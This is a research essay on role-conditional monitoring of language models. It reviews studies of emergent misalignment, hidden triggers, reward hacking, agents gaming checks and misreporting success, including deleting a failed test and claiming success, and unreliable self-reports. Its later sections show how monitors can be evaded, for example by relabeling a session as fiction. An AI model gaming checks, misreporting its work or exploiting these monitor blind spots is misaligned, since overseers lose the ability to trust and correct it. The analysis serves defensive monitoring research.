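The third remedy includes inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to the training examples to account for the bad behavior in them. If the system prompt calls the Assistant evil, for example, insecure code is expected, so training on it shifts the network less toward malicious personas in general. Developers leave the instruction out when they deploy the model.

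Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting models also gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, such as one describing the model as "maximally truth-seeking". Across all the system prompts tested, including the malicious one, the rate of misaligned answers reached 31%. The harmless prompts did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

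Another experiment shows that triggers can be hard to guess. The training data contained 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format, among 3,000 ordinary examples. After training on this data without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt used that format. The researchers then trained ten new models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave their name as Hitler at most 1% of the time when the test had no system prompt. With the instruction restored, the rate was nearly 100%. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also led models to give that name at substantial rates, though results varied a lot between training runs.

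With a milder rewording, in which the user asks for insecure code to teach a class, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test question also mentioned a class. GPT-4o showed almost no effect.

These inoculation experiments trained models on answers they had not written, while companies often train a model on its own attempts, including its written reasoning. After training on deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 was misaligned under the original instruction 21.6% of the time if another model had written the answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. With DeepSeek-V3.1, keeping the reasoning in the training data lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. The effect may therefore be weaker in commercial training, although neither change removed it.

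### Narrow tests, small averages and masking

The standard eight-question test can miss a context-dependent fault because none of its questions are asked in the context where the fault appears. Pooled monitoring includes that context in proportion to its traffic, but if the context is rare, the fault barely changes the total and the baseline can still look clean.

As an illustration, suppose a company deploys the GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code, and 2% of its traffic carries the coding prompt. Those sessions then add

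0.02 × 22.3% ≈ 0.45 percentage points

to the overall rate of misaligned answers. If the model behaved well everywhere else, an auditor who read 100 random sessions would have a 64% chance of finding nothing wrong. An auditor who read 100 sessions with the coding prompt would find about 22 bad ones.

Masking would also require a second role whose normal behavior resembles the misbehavior. *Conditional misalignment* includes neither such a role nor a monitor, so it shows that misbehavior can be confined to one context, but not that a pooled monitor would miss it.

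With the same numbers, a separate baseline can miss most misaligned sessions if nobody checks its calibration set. Suppose the misaligned sessions get the highest scores of all, and the operator calibrates on the model's own unchecked sessions. A separate 1% threshold for the coding prompt flags one in a hundred of that prompt's sessions. More than 22 in a hundred are misaligned, so the threshold catches at most 4.5% of them. A pooled 1% threshold could catch all of them, because they make up only 0.45% of total traffic.

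Most of the triggers are topics, formats or a few words in an instruction rather than roles, so two coding sessions may differ in whether they contain the trigger. Stating that the user is a professional Python programmer, which is closer to setting a role, raised GPT-4o's misalignment less than code templates did. A trigger can still coincide with a role. For example, if a fishing-tackle shop used the fish-recipe model as its support agent, nearly every session would mention fish. The inoculation results are also relevant because businesses assign roles through system prompts, and two businesses may word the same role differently.

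Monitors, like tests, can miss kinds of misbehavior they weren't built to cover. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained safety classifiers on data that excluded seven kinds of failure, including lying about tool calls and extreme flattery. At a low false-alarm rate, the classifiers caught 39% of those failures on average. Adding detectors for conversations unlike the training data raised this to 45%.

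Dubiński and colleagues call their small-scale fine-tuning a toy setting, but argue that it is still relevant in practice because any bad examples that slip into a company's training data will be mixed with far more good ones. That is plausible, but they don't estimate how often real training data contain enough bad examples to matter.

### Clean in chat, misaligned as an agent

A more realistic case involves reward hacking, in which a model passes the automatic check on its work without doing the work properly. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied it in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Dubiński and colleagues report that, in this study, models that learned to reward hack became misaligned more broadly. They add that later safety training based on human feedback, with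 prompts that resembled ordinary chat, reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it on some tests of agents.

Of these results, this one is the closest to the problem of roles. An operator can usually tell a chat session from an agent session, and the two differ in the job being done rather than in a stray cue. If most of the traffic were chat, the misbehavior rate pooled across both would fall sharply after the safety training, even though the agents had improved much less. But 70% is the upper end of a range across tests, and the models had learned to cheat during the experiment.

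MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. They measured this without the inoculation prompt, so the result doesn't show how the models behave when given a similar prompt.

### Harmful answers from a model that describes itself as aligned

The persona selection model gives a reason to expect less variation than this. If bad examples make the Assistant malicious, that should show in everything it does, including how it describes itself. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* by fine-tuning the open model Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. They asked each version 350 questions, ten times each, and had another language model rate how harmful each answer was. They also showed each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system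 and asked which one it resembled.

Versions trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice and bad medical advice gave at least one harmful answer to 87% to 93% of the questions and, consistent with this, chose the misaligned description 96% to 100% of the time. Versions trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively, yet chose the aligned description every time. When the insecure-code version had to pick out its own answer from a pair, it recognized 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its harmful ones. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split across the six kinds of data, though less sharply.

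A monitor that relied on asking the model about itself would therefore clear three of the six versions. The reason for the split is unclear. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some data strengthen harmful traits without much changing the traits behind self-description, and a preliminary analysis of activations is consistent with this. Their experiment compares tasks rather than assigned roles, but it is evidence against assuming that one sample of a bad persona's behavior predicts the rest.

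The harmful answers were also inconsistent. In every version, more questions got a harmful answer at least once in ten runs than in a single run. Repetition alone can raise the share considerably. If every question had the same 10% chance of a harmful answer, about 65% of questions would get at least one in ten runs, which matches the 65% for the insecure-code version. An evaluator who asks each question only once can easily conclude that a context is safe when the model gave a harmless answer by chance.

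### Rates by scenario in released models

A released model can misbehave even if nobody trained it to. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute reviewed how models had behaved in its tests of hacking skill, which had rules about which systems the models were allowed to attack. Every model tested broke those rules some of the time without being prompted to. When asked afterward, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, which fits the finding that self-reports are unreliable.

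*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. In one, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then said it had converted the tests. AISI and Zhang each looked at one kind of work, so their figures can't show whether the same models behave better in other kinds.

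Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, come closer to comparing roles. They gave models eight settings with an opportunity to score well by doing something the user would not want, and several of these are recognizable jobs:

- A sales agent is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by recording invalid sales.
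- A support agent is supposed to give every customer a link for rating the conversation, but could leave it out when the customer is angry.
- An email assistant decides which messages the user should read, and one of them recommends a better email assistant.
- A data-entry agent finds that the file describing one task is empty and could invent an answer.

Every leading model tested took such opportunities in most of the settings. On average, rates were highest in sales, in easy programming problems with one faulty test, and in multiple-choice questions where the prompt revealed that a wrong answer would score well. The ranking of settings differed between models, so an operator can't assume that the riskiest role for one model is the riskiest for another.

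The effect of training and instructions also depended on the setting. After reinforcement learning on reasoning, the average rate for open models was 43% higher in the settings without code and 301% higher in those with code. Telling models not to use the specific trick brought the rate close to zero in sales but helped much less in the programming problems.

These gaps don't cleanly measure how role affects behavior, because the settings differ in both the temptation and how misbehavior is scored. In sales, reaching the quota counts as misbehavior, while the support score is the difference between how often the agent omits the link for angry customers and for friendly ones. A fair comparison would offer the same temptation in several roles. Most of the models were also from 2025, such as Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.

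Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, is a public record of safety tests that covers newer models. It reports that agents cheated in 0.8% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so it doesn't show whether cheating is concentrated in a few of them. Gemini 4 Neon could have cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario, or in every run of two scenarios and none of the other 23.

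*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan publishes results by environment, which would help to distinguish these cases. But the tests repeat each variant of a scenario only five times. An agent that cheats 45% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing all five runs without cheating. Even the overall averages are uncertain, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. These data can reveal a scenario in which a model nearly always cheats, but not the difference between a 2% rate in one role and an 8% rate in another.

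Larger experiments show that context can greatly change how often agents cheat, even when the job stays the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents rarely cheated alone, but most cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did when the shared record showed that the cheat had been accepted. The cheating carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

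A baseline for the agents' role would pool those last two groups. If one agent in ten had a cheating neighbor, the baseline cheating rate would be 6.2%, which describes neither group. Separate baselines by role can therefore have the same problem as the pooled baseline, on a smaller scale, when misbehavior depends on something other than role.

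## Scoring behavior given the role

After identifying the role that the context assigns, a monitor must score how suspicious a behavior is in that role. Statistical theory defines an ideal score, but computing it requires information that operators rarely have. Researchers have tested practical substitutes on tabular data, images and text. Conditioning on context helped a great deal in some tests and hardly at all in others.

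### The ideal score when the role is known

Let p(x | k) be the distribution of normal behavior in role k and q(x | k) the distribution of misbehavior in the same role. As before, πₖ is the role's share of normal sessions, and ρₖ is its share of misbehaving ones. The likelihood ratio of role and behavior together is

Λ(x, k) = (ρₖ / πₖ) × q(x | k) / p(x | k)

The ratio Λ is how many times more common the pair (x, k) is among misbehaving sessions than among normal ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging the sessions with the highest Λ catches at least as much misbehavior as any other rule with the same false-alarm rate, including rules that ignore the role.

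Rules that ignore the role can do much worse than rules that use it. In the earlier example of support and fiction sessions scored for hostility, suppose that only support sessions misbehave. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best rule without the role flags scores between about 2.65 and 3.02, since most higher scores come from ordinary fiction. It catches 15% of the misbehavior. The best rule with the role never flags fiction, so all its false alarms can come from support sessions, and it catches 76%.

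Relative entropy measures the loss without reference to a threshold. The relative entropy D(Q‖P) is the average of log(Q/P) over sessions drawn from Q, the distribution of misbehaving sessions, where P is the distribution of normal ones. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. The chain rule splits it into two parts:

D(Q‖P) = D(ρ‖π) + Σₖ ρₖ D(q(x | k) ‖ p(x | k))

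The first part measures whether misbehavior is concentrated in certain roles, and the second measures how different it looks within each role. In the example, the two parts are 0.11 and 4.50, which add up to 4.61 (in units based on natural logarithms).

The chain rule can also start with behavior. The total then equals the relative entropy of behavior alone plus the average of D(q(k | x) ‖ p(k | x)), which measures how much the likely roles behind a given behavior differ between misbehaving and normal sessions. Relative entropy is never negative, so discarding the role can't add information. In the example, behavior alone accounts for 1.81 of the 4.61. Discarding the role loses the rest because a score of 3 usually comes from fiction in a normal session but always from support in a misbehaving one.

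A further split separates the two kinds of deviation. If z is the persona that the model enacts in role k, then

D(q(z, x | k) ‖ p(z, x | k)) = D(q(z | k) ‖ p(z | k)) + Σ_z q(z | k) D(q(x | k, z) ‖ p(x | k, z))

The first term on the right is the role-choice part, which is large when misbehaving sessions involve personas that the role doesn't normally call for. The second term is the within-role part, which is large when the usual personas behave unusually. A monitor can't observe z directly, so it generally has less information than this total.

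Operators rarely know q(x | k) either, because they can't list every way a model might misbehave. Many anomaly detectors model only normal behavior and flag behavior for which p(x | k) is low. This matches the ideal rule if misbehavior is spread evenly over all possible behaviors and is equally common in every role. Even then, a single cutoff on p(x | k) would flag fiction more often than support, because normal fiction varies more and so has lower density nearly everywhere. To make scores comparable across roles, an operator can replace each density with a rank, the share of normal sessions in the same role that look at least as unusual.

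### Dividing a false-alarm budget among roles

Suppose the operator can tolerate false alarms on a share α of all normal sessions. If role k has false-alarm rate αₖ and its ROC curve is Rₖ, the task is to maximize

Σₖ ρₖ Rₖ(αₖ), subject to Σₖ πₖ αₖ = α

Giving every role the rate α is one solution that satisfies the constraint. To find the best one, the operator can ask what one more false alarm would buy in each role. If it would catch two more misbehaving sessions in coding but only one more in support, the operator should move alarms from support to coding. Each further alarm usually buys less than the last, so the gain shrinks until

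(ρₖ / πₖ) R′ₖ(αₖ) = λ

for every role that receives alarms, where R′ₖ is the slope of the ROC curve and λ is the same number for all of them. The slope equals the likelihood ratio at the role's threshold. When higher scores always mean a higher ratio, this condition therefore leads back to the ideal rule of flagging every session for which Λ is at least λ.

In the two-role example, misbehavior scores three standard deviations above normal in both roles. Equal false-alarm rates are best if misbehavior is equally common in both. If it is ten times as common in a fiction session as in a support session, the best division of a 1% false-alarm budget flags 4.2% of normal fiction sessions and 0.64% of normal support sessions. The detector then catches 80% of all misbehavior, compared with 75% for equal rates and 51% for a pooled threshold. Most of the improvement comes from giving each role its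 own threshold, and optimizing the division adds only five points.

The calculation can also include harm. If missing a threat to a customer is five times as bad as missing a fault in a story, the operator multiplies the number of detections in customer support by five before comparing it with the number in stories.

To find the best way to divide false alarms among roles, the operator must estimate how common misbehavior is in each role and what it looks like there. A bad estimate can leave a role almost unprotected. Setting the same false-alarm rate for every role requires only data from normal sessions, and it prevents one role's users from bearing most of the interruptions. Equal rates are therefore a sensible default until the operator has good evidence for a different division.

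### Conditional anomaly detection

The context often includes more than a label. A support session may also have a language, a time of day and a type of customer, and no operator could build a separate baseline for every combination. Song, Wu and colleagues (2007) proposed a general method for this problem in *Conditional Anomaly Detection*. They worried that users abandon detection software that reports too many unremarkable cases. Their method divides the attributes of each case into environmental attributes, such as the time of day, which are never suspicious in themselves but affect what to expect, and indicator attributes, which can reveal an anomaly.

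As *Adaptive graph-based algorithms for conditional anomaly detection and semi-supervised learning* (2026) describes it, the method models each group as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and learns how the two sets of clusters correspond. If Uᵢ are the clusters of contexts and Vⱼ the clusters of behavior, the density of behavior x in context c is

p(x | c) = Σᵢ p(Uᵢ | c) Σⱼ p(Vⱼ | Uᵢ) p(x | Vⱼ)

The monitor identifies the kind of context, looks up how often each kind of behavior occurs there, and computes how well x fits those kinds. A low score indicates an anomaly. Song and colleagues gave three algorithms for learning the model. One fits everything at once, one fits the clusters first and then the links between them, and one fits the two sets of clusters and the links separately.

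If the context is just a role, each role becomes its own Uᵢ. All roles then share one set of behavior clusters and differ in how often each cluster occurs. Hostile dialogue might be one cluster, with a high probability in fiction and a tiny one in support. Because common roles supply the data for the clusters' shapes, a rare role needs only enough data to estimate its cluster frequencies. The weakness is that a role with a slightly different version of a behavior is still modeled with the shared version.

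A simpler approach uses a contextual z-score,

z = (x − μ(c)) / σ(c)

where μ(c) and σ(c) are the mean and standard deviation expected in context c. *Dealing with Uncertainty in Contextual Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives 2 as a typical threshold. It estimates the mean and the standard deviation with separate models, so that it can distinguish behavior that naturally varies from a baseline that is itself uncertain because the context is rare.

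### Local outlier factor

The local outlier factor (LOF) makes no assumption about the shape of normal behavior. It compares how crowded the data are around a session with how crowded they are around that session's neighbors. Let N(x) be the m normal sessions nearest to x, let d(x, o) be the distance between x and one of them, o, and let r(o) be the distance from o to its own m-th nearest neighbor. Then

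reach(x, o) = max(d(x, o), r(o))

density(x) = 1 / (average of reach(x, o) over N(x))

LOF(x) = (average of density(o) over N(x)) / density(x)

A value near 1 means that the region around x is about as dense as those around its neighbors, and a value well above 1 means that x is isolated. The maximum in the first line stops tiny distances between near-duplicates from producing very large densities.

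LOF still needs role labels, as does the density correction for machine sounds. Without them, a hostile support session blends in with its fiction neighbors and gets a value close to 1. The session shows up as isolated only if the operator restricts N(x) to sessions from the same role.

*Flow-CAD* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared LOF, a version of conditional anomaly detection and twelve other detectors on 20 data tables, with subjects ranging from fish to power plants. Five of the fourteen detectors, including its own, separated context from behavior. To create anomalies, the researchers picked random rows and shifted every behavioral value by 10% to 50% of its range, leaving the context unchanged. They ranked the detectors on each table by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when the top-scoring rows are mostly anomalies.

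The paper's own detector had an average rank of 1.9, compared with 4.1 for conditional anomaly detection, 6.35 for the best detector that didn't separate context, and 11.85 for LOF. Differences on individual tables were sometimes very large. On Parkinson's disease data, conditional anomaly detection scored 0.75 and LOF scored 0.02.

However, a simple detector that ignores context ranked first on four tables. It builds a histogram of each column and adds up how unusual a row's values are. These tables had six to ten behavioral columns, and the researchers shifted all of them in the altered rows, so those rows probably looked odd even without context. Separating context from behavior also didn't guarantee success, since one of the five detectors that did so had an average rank of 11.9. The test somewhat favors conditional methods because the researchers made the anomalies by breaking the link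 between context and behavior.

### Distances that use the role, ignore it or guess it

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case is from an average, allowing for how much each feature varies and how features vary together. In one dimension, the squared distance is just the squared number of standard deviations. For a list of features f(x), the squared distance to role k is

Mₖ(x) = (f(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μₖ)

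where μₖ is the role's average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records the variation around those averages and is usually shared by all roles. A class-blind version, M₀(x), uses the average μ₀ and covariance Σ₀ of all the data together.

Most of the evidence about these distances comes from image recognition, where the classes are kinds of object and the features are a network's internal activations. The detector isn't given an image's true class, so it computes the distance to every class and keeps the smallest. "Class-conditional" in this field therefore means judging an image by its nearest class.

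Scoring a session by its distance to the nearest role, rather than to its known role, can hide misbehavior, as the two-role example showed. A support session with a hostility score of 3 has a squared distance of 9 from the support average, 2.8 from the pooled average and only 1 from the average for fiction, the nearest role. The image method also uses the nearest class, so if it fails to beat a class-blind distance, that is weak evidence against using a role that the operator knows.

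In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) used a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to detect pictures of house numbers. The nearest-class and class-blind distances tied, each with an AUC of 93.92%.

The nine directions in feature space with the most variation were enough to classify the photographs with 94.1% accuracy, while the other 503 gave only 20.5%. But the 503 were better for detection, where the nearest-class distance had an AUC of 94.05% with them and 88.09% with the nine. House numbers stood out in features that hardly differ between classes, so information about the classes was of little use for detecting them.

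Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, tested a harder case, in which the abnormal images were ordinary photographs of other objects. They also proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance,

Mₖ(x) − M₀(x)

again taking the smallest value over classes. It corresponds to a likelihood ratio between a model of one class and a model of all the data. The table gives AUCs from both studies, which used different networks.

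| Normal images | Abnormal images | Class-blind | Nearest class | Relative | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 93.9% | 93.9% | not tested | Kamoi and Kobayashi |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 83.8% | 88.5% | 89.7% | Ren and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 52.9% | 74.9% | 81.0% | Ren and colleagues |

In the last row, the class-blind distance is barely better than guessing. With a hundred normal classes, a photograph of an unfamiliar object lies well inside the overall spread even though it belongs to none of those classes.

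The relative distance helps because it cancels whatever all classes have in common. Ren and colleagues showed this in a simulation with 1,024 features, only one of which separated normal from abnormal cases. The nearest-class distance reached an AUC of only 83.13% because of random variation in the other 1,023 features, while the relative distance reached 100%. They also tried to detect text requests outside the set of intentions a system was built to recognize. With a language model that had only been pre-trained, the relative distance raised the AUC from 75.48% to 91.98%. After fine-tuning on the task, the two distances performed about equally well, perhaps because fine-tuning had already suppressed the irrelevant features.

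The same cancellation can hide misbehavior. If a feature has the same average and spread in every role, it contributes equally to Mₖ and M₀ and cancels out of the relative distance. For example, if no role normally reads stored passwords, a session that reads them is far from its role's average but equally far from the pooled average, so the difference is zero. The relative distance is suited to detecting behavior that would be normal in another role, such as the support agent's threat, but a monitor also needs an ordinary distance to detect behavior that is not normal in any role.

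### Image methods since then

Later research improved the distances but didn't settle whether classes help. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested 44 networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of normal images, the nearest-class distance missed 42.5% of abnormal images on average and the relative distance missed 41.8%. Scaling every feature vector to the same length before computing distances lowered these miss rates to 34.9% and 38.9%.

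Scaling helps because the usual method uses one covariance matrix for all classes, as if each varied by the same amount. In many networks they don't, so some classes look abnormal too often. In one network, scaling spread the false alarms more evenly, increasing the number of classes that produced them from 634 to 728 out of 1,000. The same reasoning applies to roles, so giving each role its own average is not enough if they all share an estimate of normal variation that fits only some of them.

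Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* and found that the best kind depended on the network and on how abnormal the images were. They also tried removing minor variation from the features before scoring. In convolutional networks trained from scratch, doing this with a filter built from all classes improved several distance-based scores, while class-specific filters often did not help or made detection worse. In fine-tuned vision transformers, the largest gains came from a filter specific to the predicted class.

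Researchers are still proposing new class-based distances. *MahaVar* (2026), for example, uses the variance of an image's distances to the classes. For now, an operator has to test whether conditioning on the role helps with the features they use and the deviations they want to detect.

### Baselines for individual speakers

Conditioning had a clearer benefit in a test on text. *PersonaDrift* (Lai and Mihailidis, 2025) simulated 60 days of replies from eight characters with dementia to a system that reminds them to do things such as take medicine and wash. Language models wrote the replies, and the characters were based on interviews with patients and caregivers. The purpose was to study patients, but the result is also a small collection of text by language models in assigned roles.

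The researchers gradually introduced off-topic replies and trained classifiers to find them. They trained each personalized classifier on labeled replies from the speaker being tested, and each general one on replies from the other seven speakers. They measured F1, which combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alarms that are correct and equals 1 when both are 100%. When the change came on quickly, F1 averaged 0.98 for the personalized classifiers and 0.88 for the general ones.

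Most of this gap came from one speaker, a friendly and expressive character whose F1 was 1.00 with a personalized classifier and 0.385 with a general one. The general classifier still ranked nearly all of this speaker's off-topic replies above the normal ones (its AUC was 0.995), but its threshold was in the wrong place. A separate threshold for this speaker could have fixed most of the problem without a separate model, and setting a threshold takes far less data than training a classifier.

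The personalized classifiers in *PersonaDrift* learned from examples of the same speaker's off-topic replies as well as normal ones, so their results don't show that a baseline of normal behavior is enough. The researchers also tried a detector that learned only from each speaker's first ten days, which they presumed normal, and its F1 was below 0.25 in nearly every case. That detector used a few hand-built measures of topic instead of the classifiers' richer text features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. For two speakers, the general classifier did slightly better than the personalized one in one of the three conditions.

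The image and speaker results seem to conflict partly because they use different measures. Kamoi and Kobayashi reported AUC, while the large differences in *PersonaDrift* are in F1, which depends on the threshold. The general classifiers would have looked excellent by AUC. The kind of anomaly also matters. House numbers differ from all ten classes of photograph in the same features, so a pooled average is enough to detect them, but unfamiliar objects among a hundred familiar kinds are much harder to detect without class information. For a language model, role-conditional scores should help most with behavior that is normal in some roles and alarming in others.

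### Misbehavior that is normal for its role

A role baseline cannot reveal misbehavior that is usual in the role, as in the earlier example of coding agents that force tests to pass. The ideal likelihood ratio could still detect such a practice if it were even more common among misbehaving sessions, but the operator would first need to have labeled it as misbehavior. More data from the same agents would only add evidence that the practice is normal. A role baseline can also miss misbehavior when the monitor has the wrong role, because the monitor then compares the session with the wrong baseline.

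An operator can run two other checks alongside scoring behavior given the role. Fixed rules flag specified acts, such as editing a test that the user asked the agent to pass, however common those acts are. A pooled check flags sessions that are rare across all traffic. It doesn't depend on the role label, and it can catch a practice that is common in a small role but unusual elsewhere.

All three checks have to share the false-alarm budget. If each has its own 1% rate, as many as 3% of normal sessions may raise an alarm. With rates α_rules, α_pooled and α_role, the combined rate is at most

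α_rules + α_pooled + α_role

and it is lower if the checks often flag the same normal sessions. It makes sense to start with the rules, because many of them have no threshold to adjust. The operator measures how often they flag trusted normal sessions and divides what remains between the other two. If the rules alone use up the budget, someone has to narrow them or find a cheaper way to review their alarms.

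If the operator divides a 1% budget into 0.1% for rules, 0.2% for a pooled check and 0.7% for role baselines, the role baseline for support in the two-role example catches 71% of the misbehavior instead of 75%. This is a small reduction in exchange for the extra protection.

In the earlier case of a model trained partly on insecure code, if the operator again calibrates on unchecked sessions, the role baseline catches at most 3% of the misaligned coding sessions, while the pooled check could catch 45%. But if coding were a quarter of the traffic and a third of coding sessions were misaligned, the pooled check could catch at most 2.4% of them, and only a fixed rule would be likely to catch most of them.

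The best way to divide the alarm budget among checks follows the same principle as dividing it among roles. The operator moves alarms toward the check that catches the most misbehavior per false alarm, counting only sessions that the other checks miss. A check with a modest detection rate can therefore be worth part of the budget if it catches misbehavior that the others don't.

Kamoi and Kobayashi measured a benefit of this kind in images. They combined their class-blind distance with ODIN, a score based on the network's confidence in its predicted class. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and a kind of abnormal image that they had not used to fit the detectors, ODIN alone had an AUC of 68.2%, the class-blind distance alone had 74.1%, and the combination had 86.3%. They combined the scores with a fitted formula instead of raising an alarm whenever either was high, so the size of the gain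 may not carry over to separate alarms.

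## Establishing which role the model is in

A monitor can use a role's baseline only if it has a label for the role the model is playing in the session. The label can come from the configuration (the system prompt, the agent's registered identity or a declared goal), from the input (user messages, documents and tool results), or from the model's activations, the network's internal numerical states as it processes or writes text.

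| Source | Who can alter it | How it errs |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The business or developer, and in multi-agent software the agent that starts the others | The label may be too broad or out of date, and the model may enact a different persona |
| Input | Users, and anyone whose text reaches the model | People can claim a false role, and the topic can change halfway through |
| Activations | Only someone with access to the running network can set them directly, but every message shifts them | They may reflect topic or format instead of role, and they change along with the behavior |

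In most deployments, the best default is to identify the model's role from its configuration. Users and outsiders can't normally edit the configuration, and misbehavior during a session can't change a role label that was set before the session began.

### Guessing the role from the behavior

If the role label is missing, guessing the role from the behavior itself can hide misbehavior, because a threat can make a support session look like fiction. In the two-role example, a typical misbehaving support session has a hostility score of 3, and 86% of normal sessions with that score are fiction. A monitor that picks the more likely role therefore compares the session with fiction, where 84% of normal sessions score at least 3, and clears it.

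When 90% of sessions are support and 10% are fiction, the monitor classifies every session that scores above 2.55 as fiction. It therefore flags only sessions that score between 2.33 (the support threshold) and 2.55, or above 6.33 (the fiction threshold). It catches 7.6% of misbehaving support sessions, compared with 75% when it is given the role. If it instead picks the best-fitting role without accounting for how common each role is, it catches only 0.04%, the same as if it flagged only scores above both thresholds.

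Averaging over the two roles doesn't help either. With weights of 0.14 and 0.86, the monitor's estimate is that about 72% of normal sessions would score at least 3, so such a score is too common to justify an alarm.

The 86% figure is correct for normal sessions, but it doesn't account for the possibility that a support agent is misbehaving. Operators rarely have the data to include that possibility.

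Evidence about the role should therefore come from sources the misbehavior can't affect. These can include the configuration and the user's first message, which arrives before the model has written anything. Later messages are less reliable. If a support agent starts talking like a kidnapper and the customer plays along, both sides of the conversation begin to look like a story.

### When the configuration and the persona differ

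A configured label can be wrong. A company may use the single label "assistant" for an agent that answers billing questions and writes bedtime stories, or it may let a support agent issue refunds and forget to update the label. In multi-agent software, a planning agent may write the instructions for its subagents, and an agent may declare its own goal. A label based on those instructions or that goal depends on a model's behavior, so the operator should record which person or program wrote it.

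Even when the label is right, the model may enact a different persona. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studied this in more than 2,500 conversations between pairs of agents. In one setting, a customer agent books a room within a budget while a hotel agent tries to maximize revenue. The customer agent sometimes began to speak and decide like the hotel agent, for example by proposing a package the hotel would want to sell.

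The rate of this behavior ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the setting. Models that reason before answering averaged 32.8%, and more reasoning effort made almost no difference. Telling the customer agent that it wasn't responsible for the hotel's revenue lowered the rate, but not to zero. A language model judged the conversations and agreed with human reviewers 91.1% of the time on a sample of 150. The agents used models from 2025 and earlier, so the rates may differ for current ones.

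A monitor should still use the configured label in these conversations. A customer agent that acts for the hotel has made a role-choice deviation, which stands out only against a baseline for customer agents. If the monitor guessed the role from the agent's messages, it would choose "hotel agent" and find nothing unusual. Checking whether the task succeeded wouldn't reveal these failures either, because Shekkizhar and colleagues counted them only in conversations that ended with a completed transaction.

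### Roles that users and documents declare

A general-purpose assistant's configuration may give little information about its role, and the user legitimately chooses the role by asking for algebra help or a villain's monologue. But anyone who can choose the role can also choose the baseline the monitor uses. In the two-role example, relabeling a support session as fiction lowers the detection rate from 75% to 0.04%. A customer could do this by telling the shop's agent that the whole conversation is a novel, if the monitor used that claim to determine the role.

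The operator can decide in advance who may choose which roles. For example, a user of a writing app may choose a fiction-writing role, but a customer using a shop's chatbot may not. Text in a web page or email that the model reads may not change its role. A claim from someone without permission can still make the monitor stricter, as when a user says they are a child, but it shouldn't make the monitor more lenient.

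The monitor also shouldn't rely on the model's internal representation of who wrote what. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) uses "role" for the speaker's place in a conversation, such as user or tool. It found that when the style of a text conflicts with the formal marker of its source, the model's representation of the speaker mostly follows the style. The monitor should instead get the source of each piece of text from the software that delivers it.

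### Using a mismatch as the alarm

Guessing the role from behavior becomes useful when the monitor knows the assigned role from another source, because it can then raise an alarm whenever the guessed and assigned roles differ. In the two-role example, a support session that scores above 2.55 looks like fiction and triggers an alarm. This catches 67% of misbehaving support sessions, with an overall false-alarm rate of 1.2%.

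However, about 7% of normal fiction sessions score low enough to look like support, while only 0.5% of normal support sessions look like fiction. The monitor also catches almost none of the misbehavior in fiction, because that misbehavior scores around 7 and still looks like fiction. A mismatch alarm can detect abnormal behavior only when the behavior resembles that of another role.

Database security provides an early version of this design. Bertino, Kamra and colleagues (2005), in *Intrusion Detection in RBAC-administered Databases*, worked with databases that grant permissions to roles, such as clerk, instead of to individuals. They built one profile per role because a large database has too many users to profile separately. For each query, their system predicts the role

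r\* = argmaxᵣ P(r) Πᵢ P(aᵢ | r)

where P(r) is how common role r is in the logs and the aᵢ are features of the query. This is a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features as independent within each role. If the predicted role differs from the one in the log, the system raises an alarm.

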